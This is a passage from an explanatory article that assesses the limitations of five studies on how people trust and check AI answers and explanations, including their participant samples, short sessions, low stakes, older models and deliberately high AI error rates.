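The participants in the five main studies were university students or people recruited online, and none of the studies was designed to test specialists on their own work. A pharmacist might catch a wrong answer about warfarin without any explanation, or she might stop reading carefully after a hundred correct answers.

None of the studies followed people for long. The online sessions typically took between 14 and 30 minutes, which is too short to show whether people learn when to open a link or stop noticing the links. Participants also had little at stake, so their ratings are a weak measure of trust. Cohen and colleagues paid ten shekels for each right answer, while participants in the other four studies received a fixed sum. The warfarin user might check much more carefully than these participants did, or be too worried to do anything but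 follow the advice.

The models were also older than those people now use. The most recent was ChatGPT-5, and the others included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Google's AI search from early 2024. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models and compared them with the originals. Based on that comparison, they expected no substantial change in their results, but they didn't test the new explanations on people.

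Better models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, and that could matter more than their style. Researchers need wrong answers to measure recovery, so the AI was wrong about 30 to 50% of the time in the four studies that measured decisions. People who find one error in every hundred answers may check far less often than people who find one in every two or three, and they would then miss a larger share of the errors.
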